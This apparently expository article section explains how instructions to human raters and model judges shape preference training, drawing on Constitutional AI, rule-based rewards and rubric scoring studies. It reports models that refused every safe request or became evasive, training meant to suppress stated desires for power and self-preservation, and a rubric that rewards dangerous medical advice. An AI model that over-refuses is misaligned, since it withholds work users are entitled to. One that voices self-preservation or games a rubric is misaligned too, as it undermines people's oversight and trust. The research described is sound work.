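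With only one model per version of the instructions, a difference could come from the particular raters or from chance in training. With four per version, there are 70 ways to divide the eight models into two equal sets. If the instructions made no difference, all four version A models would hedge more than all four version B models only 1 time in 70, or 1.4% of the time.

Suppose hedged responses win 55% of comparisons under version A and 48% under version B. About 800 independent judgements per version would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference in the labels. With the same starting share (20%) and β (0.1) as in the compliments example, training to the optimum would raise the share of hedged responses to 65% under version A and lower it to 10% under version B.

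Measuring every stage also shows where an effect disappears. If the two sets of labels are the same, raters ignored the sentence or were already following it. If the labels differ but the reward scores don't, the reward model failed to learn the difference, perhaps because it had too few suitable pairs. If the scores differ but the models behave alike, the penalty for moving away from the starting model may be too strong, or training may have stopped too early.

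One experiment would settle the question for only one rule and one starting model. It would also leave out the new comparisons that developers often collect as the model changes. If a model starts to hedge more, raters see different responses in the next round, which could strengthen the effect or lead them to correct it. Researchers could test this by running several more rounds, with each group judging new responses from its own model under its original instructions.

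## Giving the instructions to a model instead of a person

A developer would need eight groups of human raters to test a single sentence about humility in the instructions. If the rater is a language model, the developer can change the sentence, have the model judge the same pairs again and compare the two sets of labels. A model's judgements are also far cheaper than a person's. When the company changes its policy, a model can relabel the entire dataset, whereas the company may have to throw away human labels made under the old policy.

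Anthropic also tried AI feedback because anyone can read a page of principles, while nobody can read all of the tens of thousands of labels used in human feedback and work out their combined effect.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant without the evasiveness of Anthropic's earlier models. They started with a model that human feedback had trained only to be helpful, and wrote 16 principles about harm for each of the two stages of training:

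1. The model answers a prompt meant to provoke harm. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. The model criticises its answer according to a principle picked at random, such as one that asks how the answer is harmful, unethical or illegal.
3. It rewrites the answer to fix those faults. It goes through four rounds of criticism and rewriting for each prompt.
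4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
5. The new model writes two responses to each provocative prompt. A separate feedback model reads both, along with a principle such as one favouring what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say, and gives each a probability of being the better one.
6. The researchers train a reward model on these judgements and use it for reinforcement learning.

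The feedback model replaced human raters only for the harmlessness labels. The reward model learned from 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made by the feedback model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people. Crowdworkers also wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts and judged the finished models.

Unlike a rater's click, the feedback model's label includes a degree of confidence. If it gives response A a probability of 80%, the loss is

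loss = −0.8 log P(A beats B) − 0.2 log P(B beats A)

The loss is lowest when A scores log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, above B. If the label only named A as the winner, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. Using probabilities worked much better than naming a winner. When the researchers had the feedback model reason in writing before it chose, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the trained models gave more extreme responses. Limiting every probability to between 40% and 60%, which makes the ideal gap at most 0.41, led to better behaviour.

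Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human harmlessness labels, and the new models were almost never evasive. But the comparison somewhat favours the new method. Anthropic had collected the human labels when it simply asked raters about harm, which probably rewarded evasive answers. For the new tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless.

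Models trained for too long with this method could be harsh with users, or add stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage accusatory or exaggerated responses, and thought this helped. They didn't measure the improvement, so their impression is only suggestive evidence that the new wording changed the model's tone.

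### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

A principle like "choose the less harmful response" does not define harm, so the definition is left to the feedback model. OpenAI wanted tighter control over when its models refused and how they phrased their refusals. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) warn that raters with loose instructions fall back on their own biases, which can make a model overcautious or judgemental.

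The researchers describe slightly different faults in their own project. When ranking replies to users who had mentioned self-harm, some raters favoured those that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries. The first model trained on the human safety labels, which made up just 1% of the reward model's data, refused every safe request in the test set. The instructions had asked for varied responses to each prompt, but hadn't said how often these should include an unnecessary refusal. Only a third of the safe prompts came with an example of one, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The researchers had to add bad refusals by hand before they could use the labels.

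Their alternative begins by sorting requests into three types: those the model should refuse briefly, those it should decline with particular care (such as requests about self-harm), and those it should answer. For each type, the researchers list yes-or-no statements about a response, called propositions. Examples are that the response contains a short apology, or that it criticises the user's morals. A grader model estimates the probability, φ, that each statement is true. The reward adds these probabilities, multiplied by weights, to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

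total = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Suppose a user asks for instructions for a crime. With invented weights of 0.5 for an apology, 1 for refusing, −1.5 for judgemental language and −3 for complying, three responses might score as follows:

| Response | Apology | Refuses | Judgemental | Complies | Helpfulness score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite refusal | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
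| Refusal with a scolding | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Full instructions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | −1.00 |

OpenAI doesn't pick the weights by hand. It has a model write good and bad responses on purpose, so that their correct order is known, and fits the weights with this loss:

loss = max(0, 1 − (better response's total − worse response's total))

The loss is zero once the better response is at least 1 point ahead, as it is for every pair in the table. If the weight for judgemental language were −0.5, the scolding response would score 0.95. The polite refusal would then be 0.7 points ahead, the loss would be 0.3, and fitting would make the penalty larger. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

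The researchers then compared three large models. Members of the team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them:

| Safety training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond helpfulness data | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained with rule-based rewards was slightly less safe than the one trained on human labels, but it avoided most of the unnecessary refusals. The human raters were a strong comparison group because they had months of practice and detailed guidelines. But the result doesn't show that the grader judged responses better than they did, because the human labels affected training through a reward model, which can lose distinctions that raters made, while the grader scored the model's responses directly during training.

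Mu and colleagues still had to label 518 responses themselves to refine the grader's prompts. The grader's accuracy also depended heavily on its size, with the largest model judging about 94% of propositions correctly and the smallest only 44%.

Written scales for refusals are still in use. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a scale from 1 to 5 for a model judge. The scale lists moralising or scolding among the signs of the worst kind of refusal.

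### Changing only the wording

The clearest test of wording is Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wanted to discourage models from expressing five traits: a desire for power, self-preservation or self-replication, a tendency to seek risk, and insistence on an identity of their own. They wrote four principles for each trait and had a feedback model use them to label pairs of responses. They then had the feedback model label the same pairs according to what is best for humanity, and trained a separate reward model on each set of labels.

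The paper describes this second approach as a single principle, but it used nine versions of it, such as choosing the response that is "less existentially risky for the human race". The comparison is therefore between twenty specific principles and nine general ones.

On nine tests related to the five traits, the reward model trained with specific principles did somewhat better overall than the one trained with general principles, though on some tests they were nearly equal. The general-principles model did worst on statements about self-identity, preferring the intended answer only about 60% of the time. That is understandable, since it isn't obvious why an AI's claim to an identity would be bad for humanity. But it did better than the specific-principles model on ordinary harmful content, which neither set of principles named. Specific principles seem to give more control over the behaviours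 they list, but to cover other behaviours less well than general principles do.

General wording worked on the trait tests only with the largest reward model, which had 175 billion parameters. General wording also leaves interpretation to the feedback model. Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem, because the model's interpretation of what is good for humanity depends on its training text and probably varies between languages. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that any resulting bias would be hard to detect before release.

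The researchers then trained language models with the general principles. A model that also used human helpfulness comparisons was nearly as helpful and harmless as one trained by Constitutional AI. A model trained without those comparisons became evasive after about 250 steps. Both also avoided expressing opinions. When asked whether they would say that "we should welcome immigrants into our country", they replied that they wouldn't take a position. The principles seem to have shaped the models' character in this way, but their wording may not explain all of it. Although all the language models trained on the same prompts, the comparisons used to train the Constitutional AI reward model came from different prompts as well as different principles.

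### Simple and elaborate prompts for a judge

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, tested how much guidance a judge needs. They had Llama 3.1 70B score the same responses from 0 to 9 under six different prompts. From each set of scores they built the same number of preference pairs, and used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on them. The table gives the trained model's average over five benchmarks, where the starting model scored 34.0:

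| What the judge saw and did | Average |
|---|---|
| One response, no guidance | 43.5 |
| Two responses, no guidance | 41.5 |
| Two responses, general scoring guidelines | 41.3 |
| Two responses, explanation before scoring | 41.8 |
| Two responses, guidelines and explanation | 41.2 |
| Two responses, explanation and a checklist for the task | 40.3 |

He and colleagues recommend simple prompts, and report similar results with another judge and another set of prompts. Their evidence against guidance is weaker than that advice suggests. The guidelines did little more than define 8 or 9 as an exceptional response and 0 or 1 as a severely inadequate one, which would give a human rater little help too. A much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, wrote the checklists, and the judge had to base its score partly on how many items a response satisfied, so a poor checklist could have distorted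 the scores. The researchers also added guidance only when the judge saw two responses, so they don't know whether it would have improved the best prompt. Most of the differences among the two-response prompts are under one point and could be noise.

### Why people may respond differently

Trying instructions on model judges is an inexpensive way to get ideas for rater instructions, but people could react to the same text differently. In Röttger and colleagues' study, raters agreed more often only when they had detailed guidelines. A large language model may need less explanation because it was trained on many discussions of harm and may have learned developers' preferences from earlier human feedback. That familiarity could also make it ignore an unusual definition that a careful person would follow.

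The form of the task may also affect models and people differently. He and colleagues suspect that two long responses overloaded their judge. A person can also lose track, but often notices that one response left something out only after seeing it in the other. A model reads the whole prompt again for every item, whereas a rater reads the instructions once, remembers some of them, gets tired and asks colleagues about difficult cases. A ten-page document that works well for a model could be useless to a rater with 90 seconds per comparison.

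A developer could have a model label the same pairs under ten versions of a rule, then pay people to test only the few versions that change the labels.

### Scoring against a rubric

Many questions have no single correct answer, but there are still things a good answer should include. A rubric lists these for one prompt and gives each a weight. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical conversations. Rubrics can also supply the reward in training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that checking a mathematics answer is the simplest case, equivalent to a rubric with one criterion and a weight of 1. Researchers also combine rubrics with answer checking. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right.

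Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, have a model mark each criterion yes, part or no, worth 1, 0.5 or 0. The rubric score is

score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights

Suppose a user's 70-year-old father takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and the user asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The combination can cause serious bleeding. An invented rubric might look like this:

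| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions paracetamol as an alternative | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists warning signs of bleeding | 2 | Part | Yes |
| **Score** | | **0.92** | **1.00** |

Answer A tells the user that his father shouldn't take ibuprofen unless his doctor agrees, suggests asking the pharmacist about paracetamol, and mentions unusual bruising. Answer B includes all the required facts, then says that a few ibuprofen tablets a day should be fine until the father can get an appointment. B gets full marks despite this dangerous advice, so training on this rubric would favour answers like it.

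The developer can add a criterion, "does not suggest taking ibuprofen before asking", with a weight of 8. A then scores 19/20, or 0.95, and B scores 12/20, or 0.60. But someone has to think of the criterion first, and a model in training produces many answers that the rubric's author didn't anticipate.

Weng and colleagues add a separate score for the answer as a whole, because judging criteria one at a time can miss how the parts fit together. If the judge gives A 9 out of 10 overall and B 3, and this score counts as much as the original rubric score, the combined scores are 0.91 for A and 0.65 for B. The overall score helps only if the judge notices the bad advice. For requirements such as a word limit, they also use short programs that check the answer exactly.

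In their experiments, reinforcement learning with the combined reward raised four models' average scores across five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points. In *AIR*, checklists made results slightly worse. But here GPT-5 wrote the rubrics, the judge marked each criterion separately, and the overall score could make up for what a rubric missed. The quality of the criteria may matter more than whether there is a checklist.

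No experts wrote these rubrics, and the method needed no human preference labels. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) still draws on specialists' feedback, for tasks that no program can check. Paying experts makes sense in medicine, because a doctor is more likely than a layperson to anticipate Answer B.

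### Published specifications and character training

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution cover much of what rater instructions cover, but they are written for the public as well. OpenAI meant its data labelers to use the Model Spec. Documents like these can also guide a model that writes example answers or grades responses, as OpenAI's safety policy did in safe-completion training. Anthropic's constitution began as a list of principles for AI feedback. The version Anthropic published in January 2026 is much longer and explains why the company wants the behaviour it describes.

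A published rule, like an instruction to raters, changes a model only through the training data or the reward. Readers can use a specification to see what a company is aiming for and to recognise when the model falls short, but they can't tell from it what the model learned.

In 2024, Anthropic described how it used AI feedback to shape personality in connection with Claude 3, a process it calls character training. The researchers wrote descriptions of traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. The model generated user messages relevant to a trait, wrote several responses to each with the description in view, and ranked them by how well they fitted it. Anthropic then trained a reward model on the rankings. People chose the traits and checked how each one changed the model's behaviour, but the model did the ranking, a job similar to the one Project Lily's contractors do when they score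 replies for warmth. Anthropic didn't publish a comparison with and without each description, so outsiders can't tell how much of Claude's manner came from this step.

### What people still judge

People still decide what the rules should be. Mu and colleagues assume that a company has already settled its policy, and say that designing one is outside the scope of their work. Even with a grader that detects scolding with 94% accuracy, people have to decide whether a model should scold a user who asks for malware, because that depends on values or product style.

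Human preferences also remain useful where nobody can write adequate rules. Mu and colleagues doubt that simple propositions could capture what makes an essay good. They suggest using rules for definite requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human comparisons for qualities like overall coherence.

Replacing human feedback with a model's can magnify the model's biases. Each time a developer changes the instructions, it can have people judge a few hundred of the pairs the model judged, then read the ones on which they and the model disagree. Some disagreements will be the raters' mistakes, and others will show that the model followed the instructions but the instructions were wrong.
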